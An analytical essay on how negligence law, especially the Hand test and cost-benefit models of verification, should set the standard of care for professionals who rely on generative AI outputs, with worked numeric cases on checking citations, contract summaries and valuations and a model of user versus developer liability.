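# How the cost of checking AI outputs should set the standard of care for those who use them

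## Negligence, the Hand test and what it means to check an AI output

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a written request. Lawyers, doctors, accountants and many other professionals now use it for work that clients and patients depend on, and some of what it produces is wrong. When a professional acts on a wrong output and someone loses money or health as a result, courts often use negligence law to decide who pays. Under that law, a professional who took reasonable care owes nothing, but it is hard to determine what reasonable care requires when software produced the first draft.

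A lawyer might ask an AI tool for precedents to support a motion and receive several paragraphs of argument with eight citations. She can look up the citations in a legal database in minutes and learn for certain whether each case exists. Evaluating the argument takes hours, because she has to read the cases, decide whether they support the propositions attached to them, and search for any controlling decision the tool left out.

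Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York court system's rules on AI, explains why some errors are much harder to check for than others. An error of commission is something false in the output, such as an invented case or a misquoted source, and the lawyer can compare it with the record. An error of omission is something missing that the work needed. Nothing on the page points to it, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the work that the tool was supposed to do. Checking one part of a document can therefore take almost no work, while checking another part takes as much work as writing it.

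### The elements of negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and damage (*A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty to act with reasonable care, and nobody seriously disputes that a lawyer owes this duty to her own client. Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of care the law requires.

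Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that causation has two parts. The harm must not have occurred but for the defendant's conduct, and the link between the two must not be too remote or unforeseeable. A client whose motion would have failed even with accurate citations will struggle to show that an invented citation caused the loss.

Damage means an actual injury. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but has not committed the tort of negligence. Similarly, if a lawyer's opponent spots the invented case before it harms the client, the judge can still punish the lawyer for filing it, as one did in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, but the client has nothing to sue for. Courts also tend to reject claims for purely financial loss, where there is no bodily injury or property damage. Professional malpractice is an exception,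 and without that exception most clients could not sue a lawyer over a lost case.

English law has much the same structure. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that explains how existing law applies to new technology, published a statement titled *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Whittaker, a member of its expert group, summarises it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, reporting that the drafters found no conceptual reason why negligence could not cover harm from AI and thought a careless user would probably be liable for foreseeable harm.

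Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether there was a breach. Ordinary people are held to the objective standard of the reasonable person, so a racing driver and a teenager with a new licence must meet the same standard on the road. The standard is based on how people should behave, which may be better than how they usually do, so a defendant cannot escape liability by showing that everyone else was careless too.

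Courts hold professionals to a different standard. Choi describes it as one of customary care, under which a doctor or lawyer is liable only for departing from an established practice of the profession, and following a respectable minority practice is enough to avoid liability. According to the commentary site Jotwell, the profession sets this standard, whereas a jury judges conduct under the reasonable person standard. English courts ask what competent members of the profession ordinarily do, and judges hear expert evidence and consult professional bodies' guidance to find out. Whittaker notes that a professional may be negligent for failing to test or validate an AI output, and also for not using AI where a competent colleague would have.

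It is hard to base a standard of care for AI use on custom, because the customs are still new. In one survey that Williams cites, nearly half of the law firm respondents had no AI policy and most had received no training. Some writers nonetheless think the standard is clear for lawyers. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that a reasonably prudent attorney must now know that these tools can fabricate authorities, and must verify rigorously. That is persuasive for citations, which a lawyer can look up, but it gives less help with the arguments built on them, because it is not obvious how much checking "rigorously" requires. Where custom gives no answer, a court has to weigh the risk against the burden of avoiding it more directly, and a well-known way to do this in American law is the Hand test.

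### The barge and the formula

In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C lay at a pier in New York Harbor, loaded with flour. Its owner, the Conners company, had chartered it out along with a bargee, an attendant who looks after the vessel. The bargee went ashore one afternoon. The next day a tug came to move another barge nearby, and two men from the tug readjusted the lines that held the Anna C. Soon afterwards it broke loose, together with five barges moored outside it, and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Two tugs close by had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the bargee had been gone for twenty-one hours and nobody was aboard to notice the leak, so the barge sank.

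Conners wanted full compensation. The companies behind the tug replied that Conners should bear part of the loss, because its own man should have been on board. Judge Learned Hand decided the point in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). He reviewed a century of decisions about absent bargees, found no general rule in them, and explained that there could be none because an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

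Hand put no figures into the formula and reasoned from the circumstances. It was wartime, the January days were short, and tugs were constantly shifting barges, so careless work with the lines was a foreseeable danger. The bargee had no excuse for his absence, and the story he made up to explain it counted against him. Hand held only that it was fair to require a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless he had some excuse. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night, and thought that custom might settle it. Conners bore a third of the loss from the sinking and none of the earlier damage from the collision, which a bargee could not have prevented.

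Hand measured the care of the party claiming damages, a detail that many retellings omit. It matters for AI because the lawyer in the example can be on either side. She could be the one who harmed her client, or the one harmed by a defective tool if she sues the company that made it.

The Hand test has since become, in the words of Perry (2024), "the conventional definition of reasonableness". Harvard's *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law*, a teaching essay, illustrates it with a chimney. Suppose there is a one per cent chance that a spark from my chimney will do $10,000 of damage to my neighbour's roof. The expected loss is $100, so I am negligent if I don't fit a spark-catcher that costs $80, but not if it costs $200. Even if the fire happens, the cost should be compared with the $100 expected loss, because the $10,000 actual loss leaves out how unlikely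 the fire was.

The same essay shows why economists apply the test to each further unit of care rather than to care as a whole. In its example, fireproof paint costs $30 a coat. One coat cuts the expected loss from $100 to $10, and a second cuts it from $10 to nothing. Two coats cost $60 and save $100, so a court that looked only at totals would require both. But the second coat costs $30 and saves only $10, so reasonable care requires just one.

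Feldman and Kim (2002) point out in *The Hand Rule And United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand faced a choice between two options, having a bargee aboard or not, and that the incremental version of his test is a later refinement. That version is the useful one for AI outputs, because they can be checked in steps. The lawyer can confirm that the cases exist, then read them, then research the question afresh to see what is missing. A court that treats these steps as one may excuse her from the first, which takes minutes, because all three take days, or it may require all three because the first is so valuable.

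Perry argues that the Hand test ignores the harm that precautions can do to other people, so it overrates measures that protect one person by endangering another. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* warns that even small errors in applying the formula distort how much care people take. The inputs are also hard to measure for AI. Williams finds no body of evidence on how often legal AI tools fail at particular tasks, how badly they fail, or how likely a reviewer is to catch the failure. A court can still use the test when the burden of checking and the expected harm are far apart, as they are for a citation lookup, but close cases will rest on estimates.

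### Strict liability and the cheapest cost avoider

Negligence is one of two main ways to allocate accidental losses. The other is strict liability, under which defendants pay for the harm their activity causes, however careful they were. Yet both rules give a rational defendant the same reason to take care. Someone who must pay for every fire will still buy the $80 spark-catcher but not the $200 one, because paying for the occasional fire is cheaper.

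To apply negligence, a court must work out the right level of care, whereas under strict liability it need only ask who caused the harm. A defendant who takes due care is not liable under negligence for the accidents that still happen, so has no reason to do less of the risky activity. The Harvard essay gives the example of truck drivers, who will make too many trips if due care frees them from paying for collisions. Likewise, a law firm that checks each AI-assisted filing with due care has no reason to count the errors its checks miss when it decides how many filings to produce this way. But strict liability can discourage useful new products and make victims careless. Choi adds that it only prompts developers to use what they know about preventing harm, which is of little help if they do not know how to prevent it cheaply.

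In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave the most influential answer to the question of which party should bear a loss. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls the book the most important in tort theory in fifty years. Calabresi looked for the cheapest cost avoider, the party able to prevent a loss at the lowest cost. If a victim can avoid a $10 loss by spending $2 and the injurer can avoid it only by spending $9, the victim should take the precaution. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Hirschoff built a test for strict liability on this idea. A court would ask which party was better placed to weigh the costs and benefits and act on the result, and would place the loss on that party without weighing the costs and benefits itself.

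The lawyer looks like the obvious person to catch an invented citation, since a lookup takes her a few minutes. That calculation changes when thousands of lawyers do the same lookup. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* observes that a maker changes a design once, while users must constantly guard against its flaws, which adds up to a huge burden. Segal (2026) goes further and argues that tort law already focuses too much on the person who used the algorithm and too little on those who control its training and monitoring.

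One party's duty can also depend on the other's conduct. Feldman and Kim give an example with an expected loss of $100, in which the injurer can remove the risk entirely for $60 and the victim can halve it for $40. If neither acts and the court takes each party's inaction as given, both fail the Hand test. If the court instead assumes that the injurer spent the $60, as economists' standard model does, the victim's $40 would not have reduced the loss, and only the injurer is negligent. If the injurer is a software company and the victim is a lawyer using its AI, the care the lawyer owes depends on how much error the company should already have removed.

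### Why checking is the central precaution

Three parties recur in disputes over AI errors. The user is the person, usually a professional, who acts on an output. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use, such as a law firm, a hospital or an airline with a chatbot. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or a product based on it. These roles can overlap. For example, a lawyer who practises alone and subscribes to a research tool is both user and deployer.

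The AI error that has drawn the most attention is the hallucination, a plausible but false output, such as a court case that does not exist. The remedy is verification, which means checking an output against an independent source before acting on it. A lawyer can check a citation against a law report or a legal database. Asking the same tool whether its citation is genuine does not count, because both answers come from the same source.

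The Law Gazette notes that poor legal work often reveals itself through clumsy drafting or obvious inconsistencies, whereas AI text is typically polished and coherent even when the underlying reasoning is incomplete. A supervisor can therefore check a junior's memo by skimming it for warning signs, but reading is a poor check on AI output when right and wrong answers read alike. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) finds the same problem in *Mata*, where the tool presented fabricated authorities with no signal of its limits and no pointer to a source that could have exposed them.

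Producing text also now takes almost no effort. Sarel writes in *Restraining ChatGPT* that convincing, humanlike text is available at the click of a button, but that verifying whether its sources exist takes effort and possibly some expertise. A tool that drafts a brief in a minute does not shorten the time a person needs to read the cases it cites. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems* (2026) warns that checking may sometimes take more effort than doing the work by hand.

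A user has few precautions other than checking, because she cannot retrain the model. Williams lists what a lawyer can do when checking is expensive: turn down the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for parts she can verify, verify everything at full cost, or verify what she can and accept the remaining risk. Relying on the tool with no review is not on the list. Market pressure will not reliably produce enough checking unless liability adds to it. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each deployer pays the whole cost of its own verification, while much of the benefit, in shared tools and safety knowledge, goes to others.

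### The proposal and the rival view

One proposal is that the care a person owes when relying on an AI output should depend on whether the output can be checked, how much checking costs, and how well it works. Skipping a cheap and effective check would be negligent. Skipping one that is ruinously expensive or would not catch the error would not be negligent in itself, although using the tool for that task might be.

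The proposal has some support in existing guidance. The American Bar Association told lawyers in 2024 that the appropriate amount of verification depends on the tool and the task.

On the rival view, the duty to check is fixed, whatever checking costs. ACC Docket's *When AI Addiction Becomes Professional Negligence*, an article for in-house lawyers, says that courts and regulators expect lawyers to verify every citation, fact and legal principle, however they obtained it. White & Case's *Verify, Guide, Train* (2026) reads the recent American sanctions cases as applying an old obligation to a new tool, with the burden still on lawyers. An English tax tribunal, in a passage quoted in Legal Futures' *The evolving standard*, held that the human who relies on AI "bears the responsibility for the accuracy". This view has force because judges and clients act on a lawyer's word and cannot see how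 much checking the lawyer has done.

The two views agree about the eight citations but disagree about the argument, where a thorough check means doing the research again. On the fixed-duty view, that burden can be a reason not to use the tool, but never a reason to check less. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) follows this reasoning and concludes that lawyers' paramount duties make checking unavoidable, and that the time it takes will often cancel whatever the tool saved. A reply in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, objects that Yuvaraj offers no new empirical evidence that checking cancels the savings, and how often it does is indeed an empirical question.

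## How the cost of checking enters the duty of care

How much checking a user owes depends on what else she could do with the output. Once a tool has drafted something, a lawyer can rely on it unchecked, check it first, or set it aside and do the work by hand. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) formally models the same three choices, and most of the options on Williams's list combine them. A court applying the Hand test would compare the choices by adding the effort each one takes to the harm expected from errors that get through.

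### Comparing the three choices

The error rate, p, is the chance that the output is wrong in a way that matters, and the loss, L, is the harm if someone acts on the error. The verification cost, k, is the time, money and expertise that one check takes. The detection rate, m, is the chance that the check catches an error if there is one. The cost of doing the work by hand is h, and p_h is the chance that the person doing it gets it wrong. The expected costs are as follows.

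- Relying on the output unchecked costs p·L.
- Checking it costs k + p(1 − m)L, because the user pays for the check every time and a share of the errors, 1 − m, slips past it.
- Doing the work by hand costs h + p_h·L.

Due care is the option with the lowest total expected cost. A check removes p·m·L of expected loss, where p is the probability that the output is wrong, m is the probability that the check catches the error, and L is the loss if the error goes uncaught. Checking is therefore better than unchecked reliance when its cost, k, is less than p·m·L. This is the Hand test with k as the burden. The formula includes m because a check prevents only the errors it catches, so a check that never catches anything is not part of due care, however little it costs.

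The rule leaves out the cost of repairing an error after someone finds it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, includes this cost. If a repair costs R, catching an error saves L − R, so the check is due when k < p·m(L − R). Huang and colleagues also allow for the chance that the person who redoes the work gets it wrong, which further reduces the value of catching an error. These refinements matter when the repair costs nearly as much as the loss, but they do not change any result in the cases below.

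The comparison counts every cost, whoever bears it. A lawyer who bore none of her client's loss would compare zero, k and h, and would always rely on the tool unchecked. Huang and colleagues find the same problem in institutions, where a perfectly rational worker may hand over too much and check too little because she bears the effort of checking and the institution bears most of the loss. Liability in negligence corrects this incentive by making the user pay for the errors that due care would have prevented.

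### Four worked cases

The figures in this table are illustrative and do not come from measurements.

| Output | Assumptions | Unchecked | Checked | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One citation in a brief | k $10, p 5%, m 99%, L $5,000 | $250 | $12.50 | not needed |
| One routine contract summary among hundreds | k $150, p 3%, m 70%, L $2,000, h $400, p_h 2% | $60 | $168 | $440 |
| The same summary, higher stakes | as above, but L $20,000 | $600 | $330 | $800 |
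| A valuation that is hard to check | k $1,000, p 2%, m 20%, L $100,000, h $400 | $2,000 | $2,600 | $3,400 if p_h is 3%; $1,400 if p_h is 1% |

The citation is an easy case even if the estimates are badly off. A $10 lookup that catches nearly every false citation is required as long as more than about one citation in 500 is false.

Suppose a law firm uses an AI tool to summarise hundreds of supplier agreements, and a mistake in a summary typically costs the client $2,000. Checking a summary against its contract costs $150 and removes $42 of expected loss. Relying on the tool is the cheapest choice, so the lawyer is not negligent even though she knows that about three summaries in a hundred are wrong. People who think everything must always be checked will reject this result, which is where they disagree most with the cost-based rule. If a mistake would cost $20,000, the same check removes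 $420 of expected loss, and she has a duty to do it.

Relying on the output and checking it have the same expected cost when the loss at stake is about $7,100. At $7,000, relying costs $210 and checking costs $213. A court therefore has little reason to find a breach in a case near that threshold, because a lawyer who made the wrong choice wasted only a few dollars in expectation.

In the last case, a tool reads ten years of a company's records and puts a value on a lawsuit against it. To check the figure, a lawyer has to trace it back through the records, which costs $1,000 and catches one error in five. She could instead value the claim herself from the pleadings and a few comparable settlements, which costs $400 because she reads far less. Comparing her figure with the tool's would tell her little, since two sound valuations of the same claim can differ widely.

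She has no duty to check the tool's valuation, because checking would remove only $400 of expected loss. Whether she may rely on the tool depends on how accurate her own valuation would be. Relying on the tool has an expected cost of $2,000. If she would be wrong 3% of the time, working by hand has an expected cost of $3,400, so relying on the tool is the careful choice. At an error rate of 1%, working by hand would cost only $1,400, and relying on the tool would be negligent. The two options cost the same when her error rate is 1.6%.

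### When checking costs too much

In the valuation, a high k rules out checking, but the user must still choose between relying on the tool and doing without it. A user is therefore not freer to rely on an output because it is harder to check. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a medical AI so far beyond human sight that the burden of checking it approaches infinity, but even then the hospital can decide not to use it.

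The cost of checking also determines which tasks suit a tool. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, concludes that a tool is worth using even with full review where checking costs much less than producing, as when it pulls dates and amounts out of documents, but not where checking costs nearly as much as deciding. In the terms used here, if checked AI work and manual work contain about as many errors, the tool with a check is worth using only when k is less than h. Yuvaraj's argument that checking often cancels whatever the tool saved implies that k is often close to h in legal work.

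That argument covers only work that somebody has to check. It doesn't cover the routine contract summary, because the stakes are too low to justify either checking it or doing it by hand. A lawyer who insisted on one or the other for every summary would spend at least $150 each time to prevent at most $42 of loss.

### Finding out the error rate

All these comparisons need a value for p, which a user can estimate by testing a sample. At a loss of $2,000, the contract summary needs checking only if more than about 10.7% of summaries are wrong. Lijo gives the sample size needed to rule that out. If every audited draft is clean, a user has to audit roughly three divided by the threshold rate to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, which here means 27 summaries. An audit has to be more thorough than the ordinary check, so suppose each one costs $400, as much as doing the work by hand.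 The sample then costs $10,800. Spread over 300 summaries, it adds $36 to each, and the total of $96 per summary is still well below the $168 per summary for checking them all. If some of the audited summaries are wrong, the firm has to audit more to be as confident.

The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion accepts this kind of reasoning, since it allows a lawyer who has tested a tool to check its output less. But the number of drafts that must be audited first grows quickly as the stakes rise. In Lijo's example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten minutes to repair it, while an error that gets through takes ten hours to put right. Checking is worthwhile unless the error rate is below about 0.85%, and showing that the rate is that low takes 352 audited drafts with no errors.

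A sample also covers less than it seems to. Williams describes a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then has it draft arguments from many long ones. Her experience is a poor guide to the new task, and she may not notice that the task has changed. Developers alter their models continuously, so even a good sample goes out of date. *The Checking Problem* recommends some easier tests for a buyer to run during a pilot. Running the same input three times and checking that the cited passages exist takes almost no effort, and reveals more about how hard the tool will be to check than one correct answer on a typical document.

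Sampling is a precaution, so a firm that relies on hundreds of outputs without testing any may fail the Hand test for that reason alone. The claimant would still have to prove that the failure to sample caused the loss. If a sample would have shown that relying on the outputs without checking each one was reasonable, the firm would have relied on the tool anyway and the client would have suffered the same loss.

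### Cheaper checks and better checkers

The standard of care rises when checking gets cheaper. Suppose a tool that compares each summary with the contract cuts the cost of a check from $150 to $30 and still catches 70% of errors. Checking a routine summary then costs $48 in total ($30 for the check and $18 in expected losses from the errors it misses), compared with $60 in expected losses from relying on the summary unchecked. A lawyer who was careful last year is now negligent if she keeps relying on routine summaries without checking them.

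The same effect appears in Lijo's model, where the reviewer chooses how long to check. He treats checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely than the last to find an error, and the reviewer stops when another minute is no longer worth it. With the figures above and a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, she should spend about nine minutes on each draft, after which 0.85% of drafts still contain an error. If better software cuts the average time to find an error from five minutes to one, she should spend about three and a half minutes, and only 0.17% of drafts still contain an error.

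A more accurate tool does not necessarily reduce the errors that reach clients. As the tool's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer should spend less time checking, and 0.85% of drafts still go out wrong. Clients see fewer errors only when the tool's own error rate falls below 0.85%, and by then she has stopped checking. The exact figures depend on how the chance of detection grows with checking time, and under other assumptions the share of drafts that go out wrong shifts somewhat as the tool improves. Even a careful user lets some errors through, so an error in finished work does not prove negligence.

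Verification cost differs between people because it depends on their access to sources and their expertise in using them. A litigant without a lawyer, for example, may have to travel to a law library and cannot easily tell whether a case supports her point. If the lookup costs her $200 and catches half of the errors, it removes $125 of expected loss and is not worth making, whereas a lawyer can do it for $10. Even when the lookup is not worth making, the litigant may have to leave the citation out.

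A lawyer cannot use the same argument because she works slowly or has no database subscription. Choi explains that the reasonableness standard considers the knowledge and skills of people in a similar position, so the relevant k is what a check costs a competent lawyer. Courts seem to draw a similar distinction. According to Solicitors Journal's *Generative AI and the Irreducible Duty*, English courts have shown some leniency to people representing themselves, while regulated lawyers' professional obligations raise the standard. Formal rules do not always make this distinction. Williams reports that where a New York judge adopts the state's model rule on AI, people without lawyers have the same duty as attorneys to review and certify their filings, although they are the least able to do it.

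Small differences in skill can matter among professionals too. In the model that Huang and colleagues use, a worker should either do all of a given kind of task by hand or give all of it to the tool, unless the options tie exactly. Two workers whose ability to spot errors barely differs can therefore end up working in opposite ways. AI makes the good checkers more valuable to their institution, while some of the weaker ones rationally stop checking and their work gets worse. A deployer should therefore choose its checkers carefully, because assigning the job to someone with a lower k and a higher m may cost very little.

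### How often the tool is used

The three-way comparison covers how carefully a user handles each task but not how many tasks she takes on. Similarly, the truck drivers make too many trips once due care frees them from paying for collisions, a problem Shavell (1980) analysed in general terms in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Strict liability solves this problem for the driver, who then makes a trip only when it is worth more to him than what he expects to pay for collisions.

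Suppose a firm used to summarise 300 contracts a year by hand, and its clients' expected loss from human error was $40 per contract, or $12,000 a year. With an AI tool, the firm summarises 3,000 contracts a year and relies on the output, as due care allows. The expected loss is now $60 per contract, or $180,000 a year, and the firm is not liable for any of it.

Whether 3,000 summaries is too many depends partly on how well the clients understand the risk. Shavell gives the example of restaurant diners. If they know the risk of food poisoning that remains after the kitchen has taken due care, they weigh it along with the price of a meal and eat out the right number of times. If they underestimate it, they eat out too often. Clients usually cannot see how much checking lies behind a piece of work, so they probably underestimate the risk too, and lower fees will lead them to buy more AI-assisted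 work than they would if they knew the risk.

Shavell also considered why courts leave the level of activity out of the standard of care. They would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce, and they are not well placed to know. He expects them to include it when the answer is obvious, as when someone moves next door to an existing nuisance and then complains. He adds that the same problem affects anything else the standard leaves out, such as research into safety technology, on which a firm will spend too little if courts never consider it. Firms may likewise spend too little on better ways to check AI output.

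Dari Mattiacci shows in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level* that any precaution can be described as either care or activity level, and concludes that care is whatever the negligence test includes. Deciding not to use a tool for a particular task therefore becomes a matter of care once courts compare the tool with manual work. This partly answers a complaint in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that the Hand formula does too little to discourage riskier ways of doing something, provided the injurer takes cost-effective precautions while doing it. A court that includes manual work in the comparison can find negligent the lawyer who should have valued the lawsuit herself, whom it would miss if it compared only checking with not checking.

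The negligence test does not consider the total volume of work. Strict liability would take it into account, but Shavell (2019), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, points out that courts generally reserve that rule for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. He thinks requiring the activity to be uncommon is a mistake, because it exempts activities such as hunting and construction however dangerous they are. Professional use of AI is already common, so it would probably be exempt too under current law.

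### Objections and replies

Many tort scholars doubt that the Hand formula describes negligence law. Zipursky (2007), in *Sleight of Hand*, notes that *Carroll Towing* was an admiralty case, not a tort case. On his account, negligence means failing to use the ordinary care of a reasonably prudent person, which he thinks is quite different from comparing costs. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, counted how often courts use the formula. Federal appeals courts cited *Carroll Towing* 57 times between 1947 and July 2002, and 25 of those citations came from the Seventh Circuit, where Richard Posner, who made the formula famous, was a judge. Hand mentioned his test in eleven opinions but, according to Wright, never used it to decide the negligence issue. In 1949 Hand wrote that the statistics needed to estimate the probability "never are" available, and that the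 formula was useful, if at all, for showing which factor decides a case.

*Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?* (2015), a reply to Zipursky, defends the Hand formula because it stops courts from treating common practice as reasonable practice. That is an advantage for AI, where practice is still unsettled. In *The American Negligence Rule* (2019), Grady thinks academics misunderstand the formula's role, and he treats cost-benefit analysis as the main constraint on what juries may find.

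Across five experiments in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, Jaeger had 1,046 ordinary people read simple accident cases that gave the burden, the probability and the loss in plain language, then judge whether the defendant had acted unreasonably. They were harsher when the burden was less than the expected loss, as the formula predicts. But a higher risk, especially a higher probability of harm, also made them harsher beyond what the formula accounts for, even when they knew exactly what the cost-benefit analysis recommended.

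A 3% chance of losing $2,000 and a 0.06% chance of losing $100,000 are both expected losses of $60, but Jaeger's results suggest that a jury would judge a user more harshly for relying on the tool that is wrong more often. The cost-based rule is therefore a better guide to which checks are worth making than to what a jury will decide. In 1949 Hand left the rule the modest role of identifying the factor that matters most, and it works well enough in that role for a citation lookup.

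Wright also objects on moral grounds that the formula adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them, while most people think it wrong to expose others to substantial risks for one's own benefit. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* similarly questions why courts should compare sums when the burdens and losses fall on different people. This is a serious problem when the person at risk gains nothing from skipping the check, such as a stranger who relies on a faulty summary. A client who agreed to skip the check in return for a lower fee is in a different position. Wright reads even the 1934 *Restatement*, an influential summary of American tort law, as meant to excuse only modest risks that were necessary for a benefit that the people at risk, or society as a whole, wanted.

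A more practical difficulty is that p is often unknown. A court can sometimes manage without a precise figure, because it only needs to know whether p is above or below a threshold, which for citations is one in 500. A user who has to guess p should guess high. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who overestimates a tool's reliability tenfold loses an average of 33.5 minutes per task, counting the errors she misses, while one who underestimates it tenfold loses about seven. Htin suggests that the figures will improve if deployers have to report failures to a central database, and if insurers, who see claims from many firms, set premiums to match the risk.

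Some cases will still depend on numbers that neither side is likely to know. In the valuation example, the answer depends on whether the lawyer's own error rate is above or below 1.6%. The claimant has to prove negligence, so she would probably lose.

Hindsight creates the opposite danger for the defendant. By trial, everyone knows which summary was wrong, and a $150 check looks trivial beside the loss it would have prevented. Htin warns that when the burden is undefined, courts tend to reason backwards from the accident to the missing precaution. He thinks AI makes this worse, since engineers can find a sheared bolt but often cannot explain why a model went wrong. Courts can avoid this by judging the policy the user followed across all the outputs. Checking 300 routine summaries would have cost $45,000 and prevented about six errors worth $12,600 in total. A lawyer who recorded this calculation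 and the results of her sample before anything went wrong is in a much better position than one who works it out for the trial.

Lawyers also have duties that do not depend on costs and benefits. A signature on a court filing is a statement to the judge, and it can be dishonest or reckless even if the expected loss is small. *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence* quotes a federal judge who described the duty under Rule 11, the federal rule on signing court papers, as a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to validate what is filed. A lawyer should not cite a case in a filing without confirming it, and the cost-based rule cannot permit her to do so. But Rule 11 also refers to an "inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so the amount of work required before signing still depends partly on what that work costs and achieves.

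A lawyer's duty of loyalty to her client further limits when she can skip a check. Choi describes this duty as an obligation to put the other person's interests ahead of one's own. A lawyer fails to do this if she skips a $150 check, keeps the money and leaves her client with the risk. She can meet the duty by passing on the saving and telling the client that no lawyer has read the contract, so that the client can decide whether to pay for the check.

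## Economic models of who should bear the loss

The comparison of relying, checking and working by hand treats the tool's error rate as fixed. But the developer can lower that rate, for example by buying better data or testing more, and has more reason to do so if it pays for the harm the tool's errors cause. However, a user who does not pay for that harm has less reason to check. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyzes this trade-off in a mathematical model with one developer, one user and a third person who may be harmed.

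### The set-up

The user is an expert choosing between a safe act and a risky one. A doctor might choose between prescribing an established drug and operating, or a lawyer between settling a case and taking it to trial. The safe act brings the user no gain and harms nobody. The risky act brings her a gain V, but with probability q the circumstances are bad and someone else suffers a loss L, larger than V. In that case the user also suffers a reputational loss d, which nobody can compensate her for and which includes how much she minds having hurt the person.

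Most of the paper concerns acts that are too dangerous to take without more information, because the expected harm q(L + d) is greater than V. Without the tool, the user would choose the safe act.

The tool recommends for or against the risky act. With probability ρ, which the paper calls accuracy, the recommendation rests on sound information and is right. Otherwise it is a hallucination, which is right half the time by chance, so the error rate is (1 − ρ)/2. An accuracy of 0.5 therefore means that the tool is right three times out of four.

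A check costs k, exposes a hallucination with probability m, and never flags a sound recommendation as a hallucination. A user who finds a hallucination ignores the recommendation and takes the safe act, as she would have done without the tool. She has no reason to check a recommendation to take the safe act, because she would take it whatever the check showed.

### When a liable user checks

Suppose the user pays for all the harm. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate their results with a gain of 4, a reputational loss of 4, a loss of 20 to the other person, a 0.3 probability of harm and a check that catches 80% of hallucinations. The first three could be in thousands of dollars. The paper uses these values only to plot a chart, and the numbers that follow come from putting them into its formulas.

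In 1,000 such decisions, the circumstances are good in 700 cases and bad in 300. A tool with an accuracy of 0.5 recommends the risky act in 525 of the good cases and 75 of the bad ones. If the user follows all 600 recommendations, she gains 4 in each of the 525 good cases and loses 20 in each of the 75 bad ones (24 of harm less the gain of 4). Her net gain is 600, or 1 per recommendation.

If she checks all 600, she finds 200 hallucinations, of which 60 would have led to harm and 140 would have turned out well by luck. Checking avoids 1,200 in losses but forgoes 560 in gains, so it is worthwhile if each check costs less than about 1.07. The simpler rule from the Hand test, k < p·m·L, leaves out the 140 good outcomes that checking prevents.

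Write A for q(L + d) − V, the amount the user expects to lose if she takes the risky act with no advice. Here A is 3.2, and it is also what she saves on average each time she exposes a hallucination. She checks when the tool's accuracy lies between two thresholds:

- lower threshold = [(1 − m)A + k] / [(1 − m)A + k + 2(1 − q)(V − k)]
- upper threshold = (mA − k) / [mA − k + 2(1 − q)k]

If the tool's reliability is below a lower threshold, the user ignores it, because even a recommendation that passes a check is too unreliable to act on. If its reliability is above an upper threshold, hallucinations are so rare that she acts on its recommendations without checking them.

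| Cost of a check (k) | Accuracy at which she checks | Tool's error rate over that range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 to 0.89 | 43% to 5% |
| 1 | 0.28 to 0.53 | 36% to 24% |
| more than 1.42 | never | none |

When a check costs more than about 1.42, she either ignores the tool or, if its accuracy is above 0.36, follows it without checking.

### User liability against developer liability

A user who pays for all the harm weighs everything that matters to society, so she checks exactly when checking is worthwhile and takes the risky act exactly when it is worth the risk. But user liability gives developers no reason to improve their tools. Users know roughly how good the technology is in general, which the paper calls baseline accuracy, but they cannot see what a particular developer has spent on improving its own tool. The developer therefore cannot charge more for a better tool, and under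 user liability it pays no damages either. It invests nothing, and users, who expect this, pay only for a tool of baseline accuracy.

Developer liability has the opposite effect. The developer pays when a user follows its tool's recommendation and someone gets hurt, so it improves the tool until further improvement costs more than it saves in damages. With the cost function De Chiara and colleagues use for their chart, the developer raises accuracy from a baseline of 0.5 to 0.63. But the user now risks only her reputation. Her expected reputational loss is at most 1.2, compared with a gain of 4, so she follows every recommendation to take the risky act and never checks.

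Developer liability can make users check too little, but it can also make them check when they shouldn't or act too cautiously. Suppose the user cares much more about her reputation, so that d is 20, and a check costs 0.2. She would check at accuracies between 0.25 and 0.96 if she were liable, but between 0.10 and 0.83 if the developer were. Between 0.83 and 0.96, she therefore checks too little. Between 0.10 and 0.25, she checks recommendations from a tool so poor that she should ignore it, because the developer will pay if she misses a hallucination. In other cases, developer liability makes her too cautious. If a check is no longer worth its cost to her and she won't risk her reputation on unchecked advice, she chooses the safe act, whereas a liable user would have checked the advice and then followed it.

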